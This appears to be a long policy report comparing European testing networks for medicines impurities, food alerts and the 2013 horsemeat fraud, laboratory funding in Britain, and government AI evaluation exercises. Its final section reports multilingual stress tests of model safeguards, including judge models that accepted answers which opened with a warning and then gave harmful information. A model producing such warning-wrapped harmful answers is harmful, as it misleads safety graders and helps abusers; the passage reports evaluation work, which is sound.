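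Even a broad scan might have missed NDMA. When Khorolskiy and colleagues scanned a mixture of three sartans, they set the instrument to record masses from 150 to 500, a sensible range for those drugs. NDMA appears at 75, so they had to search for it separately. A chemist who had read the manufacturing file and asked what else the reaction could produce would have known to look there. The extra projects would therefore be more useful if assessors helped choose the tests.

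The EMA and the EDQM have run a routine testing programme for nitrosamines in centrally authorised medicines since 2023. Laboratories compare their own results with each company's risk assessment and measurements, and check whether the company's method is good enough. The programme should catch a company that has misjudged its nitrosamine risk, but it is not designed to find other kinds of unexpected impurity.

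## Sharing alerts and testing together: RASFF and the 2013 horsemeat fraud

OMCLs began looking for NDMA in valsartan only after industry had raised the alarm. European authorities share food alerts through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF), an online network that the European Commission manages. Its legal basis is Article 50 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002. The members are the EU countries, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, the Commission and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks.

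RASFF deals with food that could make people ill. In 2013 the authorities that use it also had to respond to a fraud, horsemeat sold as beef, that seemed to endanger almost nobody. They organised a month of joint testing and collected companies' own test results, so the official and company results can be compared.

### From one country's finding to another country's shelves

In 2025 German authorities reported that three people had fallen ill with ciguatera poisoning, caused by a toxin in some reef fish, after eating snapper from India. Importers had sent the same fish to several other European countries, which withdrew it from sale. No further illnesses were identified, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EU Report on Food Safety Alerts Highlights Top Hazards, Major Incidents* (2026).

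The rules for handling a serious risk like this are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1715* (2019). The process has five steps:

1. Inspectors take a sample that fails, or a company reports a bad result from its own checks. The national authority decides whether to notify other countries.
2. The country's contact point, which must have an officer on call day and night, enters the product, the hazard and any details of where the product went. It also chooses a category. An alert means that food on the market poses a serious risk and other countries may have to act fast.
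3. The contact point must send an alert within 48 hours of hearing about the risk, even if some details are missing.
4. The Commission has 24 hours to check the alert and forward it to every member. It checks whether the information is complete and easy to understand, whether the case belongs in RASFF, and whether the same company, hazard or country of origin has come up before. It does not repeat the laboratory test.
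5. The other countries trace the product and act if they find it. They must immediately report what they did, and every member can read the reply.

Countries must send the other main categories of notification "without undue delay", with no limit in hours. An information notification is for a risk that doesn't require rapid action elsewhere, perhaps because the product never left the country. A border rejection concerns a shipment that failed a check at the EU's external border. According to the European Commission's *About the notifications*, the notification goes to every border post so that the importer cannot try another port.

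Hungary's food safety authority gives the 2025 figures in Nébih's *Riasztási és Együttműködési Hálózat*:

| Type of notification | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Alert | 1,460 |
| Border rejection | 1,428 |
| Information for attention (other countries need not act) | 1,382 |
| Information for follow-up (other countries may need to act, but not urgently) | 1,062 |
| News | 12 |
| Total | 5,344 |

Alerts rose by 14% from 2024 and overtook border rejections, according to the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026).

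### Late and uneven reporting

The 48 hours start when the contact point learns of the risk, which may be some time after a company does. In late November 2025 Nestlé found traces of cereulide, a bacterial toxin that survives heating, in infant formula from a Dutch factory. It formally notified the authorities on 10 December. In January other manufacturers also found the toxin, and notifications from different countries helped the authorities trace it to an oil from one Chinese supplier. The Commission called in the national crisis coordinators on 28 January and adopted emergency import controls on 24 February, 11 weeks after Nestlé's notification. By then the incident had affected more than 60 countries.

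The authorities confirmed no severe illness, and some of the delay was unavoidable because the source was unclear at first. The European Commission, which runs RASFF, presents the case as a success for the system, although it also mentions possible delays in detection.

The number of notifications also depends on how much each country checks. Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium send the most to the wider network that includes RASFF, which may partly reflect their large ports. In late 2025, customs and food authorities checked food supplements sold online for about two and a half months. The campaign produced 134 notifications, and most of those products would probably have gone unreported without it. The totals therefore don't distinguish countries with safe food from countries that do little testing.

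A country may also fail to answer. Guidance from the European Commission (2022) sets a standard deadline of 10 days for replying to a message flagged for follow-up. But the system automatically closes a notification if nobody answers the last request within six months, so a case can close without being resolved. To judge how serious these weaknesses are, it would help to know what share of alerts countries send late each year and what share of cases close without a reply.

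### Horse DNA in Irish beef burgers

On 15 January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) published a survey on whether meat products matched their labels. It had hired two private laboratories to test for cattle, pig and horse DNA using PCR. Food Law News' *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013) reports that, of 27 beef burgers, 10 contained horse DNA and 23 contained pig DNA.

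Nine of the ten burgers with horse DNA contained very low amounts, which could have come from shared equipment or ingredients. In the tenth, sold by the supermarket chain Tesco, horsemeat made up 29% of the meat, according to Food Manufacture's *Tesco horse meat probe into beef burger contamination* (2013).

The survey tested for something outside the usual safety checks, which nobody had done with valsartan. Ireland's agriculture minister, Simon Coveney, told parliament that the FSAI had not been acting on intelligence (Oireachtas, *Interim Report on Equine DNA-Mislabelling of Processed Meat*, 2013).

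At least one company, QK Meats, had found horse DNA in beef from Poland more than six months earlier, on 27 June 2012, and had not told the authorities. Coveney said the government might have heard much sooner if companies had been legally required to report doubts about authenticity as well as safety.

Other countries began testing after the Irish announcement. In Britain, 28 local authorities set out to take 224 samples of beef products under a common protocol, according to *Processed beef products and horse meat*, a UK government page. Coveney told parliament that the problem had affected 26 of the EU's 27 member states by mid-March. The Irish investigation found no evidence that anyone had added horsemeat to the suspect shipments in Ireland. The shipments carried Polish labels, but the investigators were also concerned about traders operating outside Ireland.

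### Why the alert system was a poor fit

The rules in force in 2013, the European Commission's *implementing measures for the Rapid alert system for food and feed*, described RASFF as a tool for reporting risks to human health. The FSAI had concluded that the burgers posed no such risk. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Food Safety Authorities Update on Meat Product Authenticity Scandal* (2013) reports that the FSAI therefore had no duty to tell other countries through RASFF and the companies had no duty to withdraw the burgers, but retailers removed them anyway.

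The fraud also created a possible safety risk. Vets give horses phenylbutazone, a painkiller that can in rare cases cause aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in people. EU law keeps treated horses out of the food chain, but inspectors cannot check a horse's records when its meat is sold as beef. The FSAI tested the burgers that contained horse DNA for phenylbutazone and found none, but other products could still have contained it.

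The fraud also did harm unrelated to health. In a later FSAI survey (2013), 51% of Irish people who used to buy frozen burgers said they were buying fewer. An alert system that covers only health risks can leave authorities without a common procedure when the public is angry, trade is at stake and nobody yet knows how far a problem has spread.

### A month of joint testing

The Commission announced a joint test plan on 13 February 2013, and the member states endorsed it two days later. The formal text, Recommendation 2013/99/EU, followed on 19 February (published in Spanish as European Commission, *Recomendación de la Comisión de 19 de febrero de 2013*, 2013). It asked member states to test for one month, starting no later than 1 March, and to report within 15 days of finishing.

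A recommendation is not binding, so the Commission offered to pay part of the cost of testing. It estimated that a test would cost €400 and paid up to 75% of that (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 19 February 2013*, 2013).

For the DNA tests, the plan set a minimum number of samples for each country, based roughly on population:

| Samples in the month | Countries |
|---|---|
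| 150 each | France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom |
| 100 each | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| 50 each | Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| 10 each | Cyprus, Estonia, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovenia |

Inspectors were to collect 2,250 samples in total, covering a representative range of beef products, mainly from shops. The smallest countries could learn little about their own markets from so few samples each. If 5% of products contained horse, ten random samples would all be clean 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while 150 samples would almost certainly include at least one positive.

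For phenylbutazone, countries were to take one sample for every 50 tonnes of horsemeat, with a minimum of five. Inspectors collected the samples at slaughterhouses, border posts and other places that handled horsemeat. Italy's maximum grant was enough for 610 of these tests, more than a quarter of the total.

The EU had no reference laboratory for food fraud, so the Commission turned to the EURL for animal proteins in feed (EURL-AP), which already worked on identifying species, and asked countries to use its recommended DNA methods where possible. The EURL-AP's *Horse meat detection* page lists a procedure for detecting horse DNA and a way to check results against a cut-off of 1% horsemeat.

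The plan used the same 1% threshold for reporting. Countries had to report the number of positive results, but they had to describe their follow-up checks only for products containing more than 1% horse. This let authorities concentrate on products where someone might have replaced beef to save money, since replacing less than 1% would save too little to be worthwhile. The threshold was not a legal tolerance for undeclared horsemeat.

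Countries also had to report every official positive result immediately through RASFF, whether or not it posed a health risk. The system could carry this information once the Commission asked for it. The obstacle in January had been the rule on what countries had to report.

### The results

The Commission published the results on 16 April, 13 weeks after the Irish announcement. The European Commission's *The EU-wide testing for horsemeat DNA and phenylbutazone* (2013) gives these totals:

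| Test | Who tested | Tests | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse DNA in beef products | Public authorities | 4,144 | 193 | 4.7% |
| Phenylbutazone in horsemeat | Public authorities | 3,115 | 16 | 0.5% |
| Horse DNA in beef products | Food companies | 7,951 | 110 | 1.4% |

The authorities ran 84% more DNA tests than the plan's minimum, which suggests that laboratories had the capacity once governments made the work a priority. They also ran more phenylbutazone tests than the Commission had budgeted for.

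EFSA and the EMA judged the danger from phenylbutazone to be very small. They estimated that the chance of a person both being susceptible to aplastic anaemia and eating contaminated meat on a given day was between 2 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. The health commissioner, Tonio Borg, concluded that this was "a matter of food fraud and not of food safety".

The 4.7% is only a rough guide to how common the fraud was. Germany has about twice as many people as Poland, but the plan set the same minimum number of tests for both, and some countries tested more than they had to. The combined figure therefore gives some markets too much weight.

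### Why did companies find fewer positives?

Public authorities found horse DNA 3.4 times as often as companies did. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the samples were independent, the margin of error was about ±0.6 percentage points for the authorities and ±0.3 for the companies. But most other explanations remain possible, because only the official tests followed a sampling plan. Companies could choose what to test, and the authorities forwarded the companies' results.

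The companies may have tested different things from the official inspectors. A shop sample is a finished product, while a processor might test its ingredients, or many deliveries from a supplier it already trusts. Ireland's agreement with its food industry covered both ingredients and finished products. The first 957 Irish tests found horse DNA only in products that the authorities already knew about. Official inspectors may also have picked suspicious brands, which would have raised their rate of positive results, even though the plan asked for a representative sample.

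Authorities and companies could also get different overall rates because they split their tests differently between countries. Suppose 10% of the products tested in country A contain horse and 1% of those tested in country B, whoever does the testing. If the authorities divide their tests equally between the two countries, they will find 5.5% positive. If companies do 95% of their tests in country B, they will find about 1.5%. The authorities' overall rate would be almost four times the companies' rate.

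Differences in testing methods are another possible cause, because the plan recommended a method without requiring it. Laboratories can set different thresholds for a positive result, so a company that ignored anything below 1% would report fewer positives than an authority that counted every trace.

Finally, companies may have kept bad results to themselves, as QK Meats had done. But for concealment to explain the whole gap between their rate and 4.7%, they would have had to hide about 270 positive results, or seven out of every ten they obtained. Some concealment is plausible, but on that scale it seems less likely than a difference in products or countries.

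Anyone using the gap as evidence against the companies should first examine the breakdown by country that the Commission published. A better design would also have had public laboratories retest a random share of the companies' samples. If the results agreed, the gap would have to come from what each side chose to test or from which results companies reported. If they disagreed, the laboratories could look for a fault in the method.

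### The 2014 repeat

In 2014, the Commission asked for a second round of DNA tests to see whether the fraud continued (Recommendation 2014/180/EU; Spanish version, European Commission, *Recomendación de la Comisión de 27 de marzo de 2014*, 2014). The sample numbers stayed the same, except for 50 added for Croatia, which had joined the EU. The Commission dropped the phenylbutazone tests because the first round had found no widespread problem.

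It also acknowledged that there was still no validated method for measuring horsemeat in beef products. Instead, it made the procedure more uniform:

1. A laboratory screened each sample for 0.5% horse or more, with any method the country chose.
2. A designated laboratory retested the positives with real-time PCR and counted only those with 1% or more. It had to calibrate the test with a control sample from the EURL.

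As with NRLs, a country could use a designated laboratory in another member state. The shared control sample served the same purpose as a Pharmacopoeia reference standard.

The positive rate in the second round was about 0.6%, down from 4.7% in 2013. Some of the fall may be due to the new definition of a positive. In the original Irish survey, nine of the ten positives were at very low levels. If the same share of the 2013 positives across Europe were at such low levels, a 1% cut-off alone would have reduced the rate from 4.7% to about 0.5%. But some countries may already have applied that cut-off in 2013, in which case more of the fall was real.

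The timing also gave dishonest traders more than two months' warning. The Commission announced the second round in February 2014, according to Europalov's *Avsløring av uredelig praksis i salg av visse matvarer* (2014), and testing could not start before 21 April. Anyone still selling horse as beef had time to stop temporarily, so an unannounced round would have been better evidence of how traders normally behaved.

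### The food fraud network

After the scandal the Commission drew up an action plan covering food fraud, testing, horse passports, official controls and penalties, and origin labelling. It also proposed stronger controls and fines that took account of a fraudster's profit. This led to Regulation 2017/625, which also governs the EURLs.

Authorities can now report suspected fraud through the EU food fraud network, even if it poses no health risk. The network consists of the Commission, the EU police agency Europol and a liaison body in each member state. A fraud notification describes the suspected deception, names the companies where possible and states whether the police or courts are investigating. If a fraud turns out to pose a health risk, the country's fraud contact must tell its RASFF contact without undue delay.

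This only partly fills the gap that the Irish authority faced in January 2013. Only the Commission and the countries directly involved can read a fraud notification. Secrecy helps protect police investigations, but a country that has not yet found the product on its market may not know to look for it. If Ireland had reported the burgers only to Britain and Poland, France would have had to learn of them from the Commission or the newspapers. The Commission now publishes monthly summaries of suspected cross-border fraud, which helps but is slow compared with a 72-hour alert.

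The network also cannot share information that a company never reports. Its rules cover what authorities tell each other, and would not by themselves have made QK Meats disclose its tests in 2012.

It is hard to tell whether the network has reduced fraud. The network handled 294 notifications in 2025, 46% fewer than the year before. Across the wider system, the Commission identified 1,755 notifications as possibly involving deliberate deception, a fall of 47%. At least part of that fall comes from a change in classification, because the Commission had stopped automatically treating pesticide residues on imported food as suspected fraud. Even without such changes, notifications could fall because there is less fraud or because authorities put less effort into finding it.

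Countries would get much better evidence by testing beef products every few years, without notice and with the 2014 method, because they could see whether undeclared horsemeat was becoming more or less common. At €400 a test, the 7,259 official tests in the first round would have cost about €2.9 million.

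## Paying for public laboratories, and what happens when budgets fall

The Commission helped countries pay for the horsemeat tests of 2013. Between scandals, laboratories still have to pay staff and maintain instruments, and the way they earn that money affects which tests they can run when the next scandal comes. European laboratories have five main sources of income, and some combine several:

| Source of money | Who receives it | What it encourages |
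|---|---|---|
| National budget | OMCLs and NRLs | Work that no customer would pay for, though a government can cut posts for unrelated reasons |
| Fee for each batch | Some OMCLs | Work on products with many batches |
| EMA sponsorship | OMCLs in the CAP programme | Testing that doesn't depend on pleasing the manufacturer |
| EU grant | EURLs | Methods, training and comparisons between laboratories |
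| Contracts with local councils | Public analysts in the UK | Cheap, common tests |

The EMA gets most of its money from industry. Its 2025 budget was about €600 million, and 91.4% of its income came from evaluating medicines and similar work, according to the EMA. Companies therefore indirectly pay for much of the CAP programme, but no company hires the laboratory that tests its product. The EU grants average roughly €460,000 for each laboratory or centre and don't depend on how many samples arrive.

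### What a vaccine maker pays

Austria publishes its batch release fees in BASG's *Verordnung des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit im Gesundheitswesen über den Gebührentarif gemäß GESG* (2026), the price list of its medicines authority:

| Service | Fee |
|---|---|
| Vaccine batch, no animal tests | €1,820 |
| Vaccine batch, with animal tests | €6,838 |
| Albumin or immunoglobulin batch | €1,820 |
| Clotting factor batch | €2,737 |
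| Plasma pool | €274 |
| Notification of a batch release | €137 |

Suppose a company has 20 batches of a vaccine tested in Vienna without animals. It pays €1,820 per batch, or €36,400 in total. If each batch contains 100,000 doses, the fee adds less than two cents to the cost of a dose. With animal tests, the company would pay €136,760, so it has a good reason to help the laboratory replace those tests.

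The authority charges €203 an hour for services that aren't on the list. At that rate, the €1,820 batch fee covers about nine hours of work, which may be enough once the method is running. But a year of one analyst's time (about 1,600 hours) to set up the method would cost about €325,000, or the fees for nearly 180 batches. A laboratory that depended on these fees would avoid a vaccine with five batches a year, however important the vaccine was.

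Fees per batch can also discourage a laboratory from relying on others' test results. The UK government's *Fees Consultation Government Response* lists the old fees for a simple product as £1,826 for testing and £367 for certification from documents alone. For the most demanding products, the fees were £11,385 and £1,849. Certifying from documents cost the laboratory less, but it also brought in less income for the staff and equipment the laboratory needed either way.

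In April 2025 the UK medicines regulator replaced these prices with a daily rate of £5,093 (MHRA (2025)). The old fee for a simple product would now buy a little over a third of a day. A daily rate matches the bill to the work more closely, but it gives the laboratory no financial reason to work faster. NIBSC's *Control Testing of Biological Medicines* explains that the UK laboratory adjusts the amount of testing to the risk and may take account of another recognised laboratory's tests. It cannot charge for the days of testing it saves this way, so it still has a financial reason not to rely on other laboratories.

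In the EU's batch release system, one clear advantage of fees is that taxpayers in a country that tests for all of Europe don't have to cover the whole cost, because the manufacturer pays the laboratory that does the work.

### The decline of Britain's public analysts

Public analysts test the chemistry and composition of food for local councils in the UK. When a council submits a sample for enforcement, only a public analyst can sign the certificate that the council may later use in court. Councils choose their analysts by tender and pay for each test. The Food Standards Agency, the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, buys some tests too, but in 2022 it gave the laboratories no direct funding to maintain their capacity, according to the agency's *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System* (2022).

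Councils then cut their sampling. In England, enforcement samples fell by 71.7% between 2014 and 2019, before the pandemic. Non-microbiological enforcement samples in England, Wales and Northern Ireland fell by an average of 79.1% between 2016 and 2021, partly because the agency ended a national sampling programme in 2016–17. The programme had cost £2.2 million a year at its peak, and the agency considered it complex and poor value, but many councils could not replace the money.

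Moran, in *Modernising the Public Analyst Service*, counted the country's analysts in 2014 as president of their professional association. Combined with the agency's figures, the count gives this picture:

| Year | Council laboratories, England and Wales | Private providers, England and Wales | Public analysts, whole UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 7 | 2 | not given |
| 2014 | 6 | 2 | 27 |
| 2021 | not given | not given | probably 23 |
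| 2022 | 3 | 2 | not given |

Food Safety News' *Impact of COVID-19 and Brexit on public analysts and food safety testing* (2021) quotes a later president, Jane White, as counting "12 labs in England, seven in Scotland" and four analysts in Wales. White was probably counting analysts in all three countries, because England and Wales together had only five laboratories a year later. If so, England had lost five of its 17 analysts in seven years, Scotland still had seven and Wales had gained one.

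All the laboratories that closed in the table were council laboratories. The last publicly run food testing centre in Wales closed at about the time of a government review in 2014, according to the law firm Gordons LLP's *Elliott Review into the Integrity and Assurance of Food Supply Networks*. By 2022 one private company did most of the testing in England and Wales.

A fall in sampling can make a test too expensive for a laboratory to keep offering. Suppose it costs £20,000 a year to keep one method accredited and its equipment running. That adds £100 to the price of each test if the laboratory receives 200 samples a year, and £500 if it receives 40. Councils told the Food Standards Agency in 2022 that they mostly bought allergen tests at £100 to £150 and meat species tests at £150 to £200, so few would pay the higher price. The laboratory then drops the method, and a council that needs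 it later has to send samples elsewhere.

The profession also has trouble replacing analysts who leave. In the agency's survey, laboratories said they were concerned about the age of their analysts. Analysts need a special qualification, and the Food Standards Agency later set up a training programme because their numbers were falling and laboratories could not plan for succession. If five of the 23 analysts retired at about the same time, the country would lose more than a fifth of the people who can sign a certificate for court.

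### What the Elliott Review advised

After the horsemeat fraud, the government asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety at Queen's University Belfast, to examine Britain's food supply chain. He published his final recommendations in September 2014 in *Elliott review into the integrity and assurance of food supply networks*. He warned that deep cuts to council budgets put effective food testing at risk, according to the Health Foundation's *Elliott Review into the Integrity and Assurance of Food Supply Networks*.

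Elliott wanted inspectors and investigators to have a resilient, sustainable laboratory service that used standardised methods. The review recommended that laboratories continue to standardise their tests for food authenticity and that the country develop a network of "Centres of Excellence", each with expertise in certain techniques. A parliamentary committee had already called for more public analysts, and its chair, Anne McIntosh, said the government now had to explain how it would provide them (UK Parliament's *Elliott Review into integrity and safety of meat products published* (2014)).

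The government accepted the review's main principles. In Defra's *Government response to the Elliott review* (2014), it made three commitments on laboratories:

- find ways to standardise test methods
- develop the centres of excellence and a virtual network
- share knowledge and capacity between laboratories

The government asked an expert group to work on standardisation, and the Authenticity Methods Working Group later responded to Elliott's recommendation on laboratories. But none of the three commitments included money for councils to take more samples or a target for the number of analysts. The government noted that laboratories had coped well with the horsemeat tests in 2013 and saw resilience as a long-term issue.

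Moran warned in 2014 that if nothing changed, the council laboratories would close within three to five years and private companies would take over. Three were still open in 2022, so Moran was too pessimistic about the timing, but right about the cause. Shared methods and a virtual network don't give a laboratory any income, and even a modernised service would, in Moran's words, "still be dependent on samples or funding".

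### The attempt to rebuild

A 2019 review of the UK's official laboratories, carried out before the country left the EU, found that they could not perform some chemical analyses (Whitworth, 2019). The Food Standards Agency reports that earlier reviews by Elliott and by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, called for immediate improvements and warned that the market might fail to provide some tests.

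In 2022 the agency considered building a central public laboratory. It rejected this for the short term because of the cost and because the Netherlands had taken 14 years to centralise its system. It also rejected relying more on private companies, citing what happened after the government closed England's Forensic Science Service in 2012. Companies took over the profitable work, and specialised tests became expensive or impossible to get. One large provider went into administration, and another suspended its toxicology work after allegations of data manipulation.

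The forensic case is a useful warning about privatisation, but police spending on forensic services also fell, from £120 million in 2008 to about £50 million in 2019, according to the agency's figures. A public laboratory would have struggled with a cut of that size too.

The agency chose to support the existing laboratories with £2.1 million a year from 2022 to 2025 to close gaps in testing, buy equipment, train analysts and pay national reference laboratories to take difficult samples. In cash terms, this is slightly less than the peak cost of the sampling programme the agency had ended a few years earlier. But it may do more for the laboratories, because it pays them to keep a skill even in years when nobody sends a sample.

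### Has control become weaker?

Having fewer laboratories doesn't always make testing worse. The largest private provider belongs to Eurofins, an international testing company. Moran, who worked for it, described its Wolverhampton site in 2014 as a purpose-built laboratory with more than 220 staff and new mass spectrometers. A small council laboratory could not easily have afforded the same. The Food Standards Agency judged in 2022 that the remaining laboratories could meet demand for most kinds of test, although demand had fallen so far that this was no longer very difficult.

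Better targeting can make up for some of the lost samples, but councils would need a large improvement to find as many problems as before. After a 79.1% fall, each remaining sample would have to be nearly five times as likely to reveal one (1 ÷ 0.209 = 4.8). The agency has added its own sampling based on intelligence. For its 2025–26 survey, it bought 845 products, tested 800 and found continuing problems with Dubai-style chocolate and food supplements, among others (Food Safety Magazine's *UK FSA Finds Persisting Compliance Issues in Targeted Survey of Retail Foods* (2026)). Scotland funds a similar yearly programme through its councils and public analysts (Food Standards Scotland's *Annual targeted food sampling programme 2024-25*).

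Food companies also run more than 50,000 authenticity tests a year through a shared intelligence network. These tests reduce the need for official ones but cannot fully replace them, because companies can withhold their results. QK Meats, for example, found horse DNA in 2012 and did not disclose it.

The overall results give some support to the view that control has held up. Food Standards Scotland reports that food safety and authenticity standards were stable across the UK in 2024, even though councils lacked the resources to clear their backlog of inspections. In Scotland, a fifth of food safety posts were vacant or otherwise unavailable at the end of that year (Food Safety News, *UK food agencies voice concerns about status of inspection activities*, 2025). But councils that take fewer samples are also less likely to notice that standards have slipped.

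Other losses are harder to replace. Councils cut back most on sampling meant to uncover new problems, and the laboratories made little use of broad screening for unknown substances. Closures also reduced the capacity to test many extra samples in an emergency. A large private laboratory could provide some of that capacity, but a council still needs an officer to collect the sample and a public analyst to sign the certificate. Britain has probably kept adequate routine testing but become worse at finding the kind of fraud that Ireland discovered in 2013.

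### Other laboratories in Britain and Europe

Laboratories that test food for bacteria and viruses have a different history, because public health bodies do most of this work in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. UKHSA's *Audit of official laboratories capabilities and accreditation status in the UK* (2025) surveyed 14 official laboratories. The number of laboratories had been stable since 2016, but that count does not show the loss of specialist staff. Food Safety News' *UK lab audit shows testing capacity gaps* (2025) reports that the number of food examiners, the microbiological counterparts of public analysts, fell by 29%, from 55 in 2013 to 39 in 2023.

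The rest of Europe shows less sign of a general decline. The Commission has continued to add EURLs, and by 2017 more countries were testing for the CAP programme than in its early years. The Dutch deliberately centralised their food laboratories and invested heavily in the new facility. But Denmark's OMCL stopped testing radioactive medicines because of civil service cuts, and Britain's NIBSC lost much of its batch release work because of Brexit.

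These cases have no common cause, which suggests that Britain's way of paying public analysts caused much of the damage. Scotland complicates this explanation, since its analysts also work for councils and their number seems to have held steady. Membership figures are also weak evidence that laboratories are doing well, because a laboratory can stay in a network for years while losing staff.

### How a network can lose a skill without noticing

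Pooling saves money because members don't all have to maintain every skill. But it also gives each member a reason to leave the expensive skills to others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose a rare test costs €300,000 a year to maintain and is worth €50,000 a year to each of 20 countries. Together they gain €1 million a year, so the network should keep it. But a country that pays alone spends €300,000 for a benefit of €50,000, so each country would prefer another to pay. If they all wait, nobody maintains the test.

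The decline can stay hidden for a long time if laboratories rarely need the skill. A laboratory may stop practising a method but stay on the network's list of those that can run it. Other laboratories then rely on the list and drop the method too. They discover the mistake only when an urgent sample arrives and each laboratory tries to send it to another.

By 2022 no official laboratory in Great Britain could test for genetically modified food, and all the samples went to laboratories in the EU. This was a reasonable way to save money while Britain was a member. After it left, EU ports sometimes detained samples, and councils waited longer for results. Northern Ireland has no public analyst laboratory and sends most of its samples to the EU.

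Britain's national reference laboratories had spare capacity and expertise in difficult tests, but public analysts often could not afford to send them samples. A network's list of which laboratory can do each test should therefore include the price and waiting time.

The Food Standards Agency learned about many of these gaps by asking the Government Chemist, an official scientific adviser, to survey the five laboratories, and it planned to repeat the survey every year. A survey is cheap, but a laboratory may overestimate what it can still do, so a network should also send its laboratories blind samples for the rarest tests. The network also needs reliable data from its members. In September 2026 the agency could not yet give its board reliable figures on food standards work in England and Northern Ireland, because it was struggling to combine data from 151 councils under a new reporting system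 (Food Standards Agency's *Local authority performance update* (2026)).

Once a network knows which skills are at risk, its members can share the cost of keeping them, much as the EU does for its reference laboratories. In the example of the rare test, the 20 countries could pay two laboratories €300,000 each a year, so that if one could not do the test, the other could. Each country's share would be €30,000 a year, well below the €50,000 the test is worth to it.

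## How governments test AI models together today

Governments that test AI models also have a network, but it is newer and much looser than those for medicines and food. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

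The members now concentrate on the science of measuring AI, though their aims differ. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency, NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

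### Three joint exercises

| Date | Models tested | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Singapore and the UK; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models in each half of the exercise | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, the UK, Australia and the EU; France and South Korea ran variations |

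The first exercise is the best evidence of how far the institutes' results can differ. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so all three could test the same model. On the maths problems, Singapore's institute initially got a score of 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US one 96.4%.

The teams then read each other's code and records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that they traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. A model that reaches its limit halfway through a calculation gets the question wrong even if it could have solved it. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

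That figure almost matches the American one, but Singapore got it only after the teams had compared their work. A country deciding whether to rely on another institute's result should give more weight to the original gap of 6.5 percentage points, because the institutes were then working separately.

The reading test produced an even larger gap, this time without any team making a mistake. The UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's full ability. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the US test.

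### What the language tests added

In February 2025 the members tested whether models' safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore gave two models up to 699 prompts in each language, and a third model judged the answers. Staff from the institutes then checked the judgments in languages they knew.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The reviewers disagreed with the judge model on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

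The reviewers also found that translating a test can change its meaning. One prompt treated copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

For the hacking tests, the UK made 800 attempts at tasks from Cybench, a public set of security challenges, and ran 130,000 samples from a French set. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved them work later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

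### Testing agents

The third exercise covered agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. These rates measure more than safety, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using a tool wrongly.

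With only 156 tasks, small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. If the tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. The two judge models' verdicts also differed from those of human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The differences were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

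The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tasks. They started from common settings and then each changed different ones, so this part compared settings more than it compared institutes. Several results would help anyone writing a shared test method:

- *The choice of tasks mattered most.* One model solved about 68% of an easier set called Intercode but only about 11% of Cybench.
- *Repeats mattered too.* That model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
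- *Randomness affected the models differently.* A higher "temperature", the setting that makes a model's output more varied, lowered one model's score but had little effect on the other's.
- *A larger budget barely helped.* Doubling the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes.

The finding on repeats casts some doubt on the language results, since the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once.

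The institutes also found faults in the tests themselves. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used the task would get the same misleading result, just as an error in a shared reference standard affects every laboratory that uses it. Overall, the reviewers found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults can make a model look less capable than it is, which in a safety test is more dangerous than making it look more capable.

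The members don't seem to have repeated the effort. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for later exercises and found none published by November 2026. If they are right, the network has published no joint results on any model released since July 2025.

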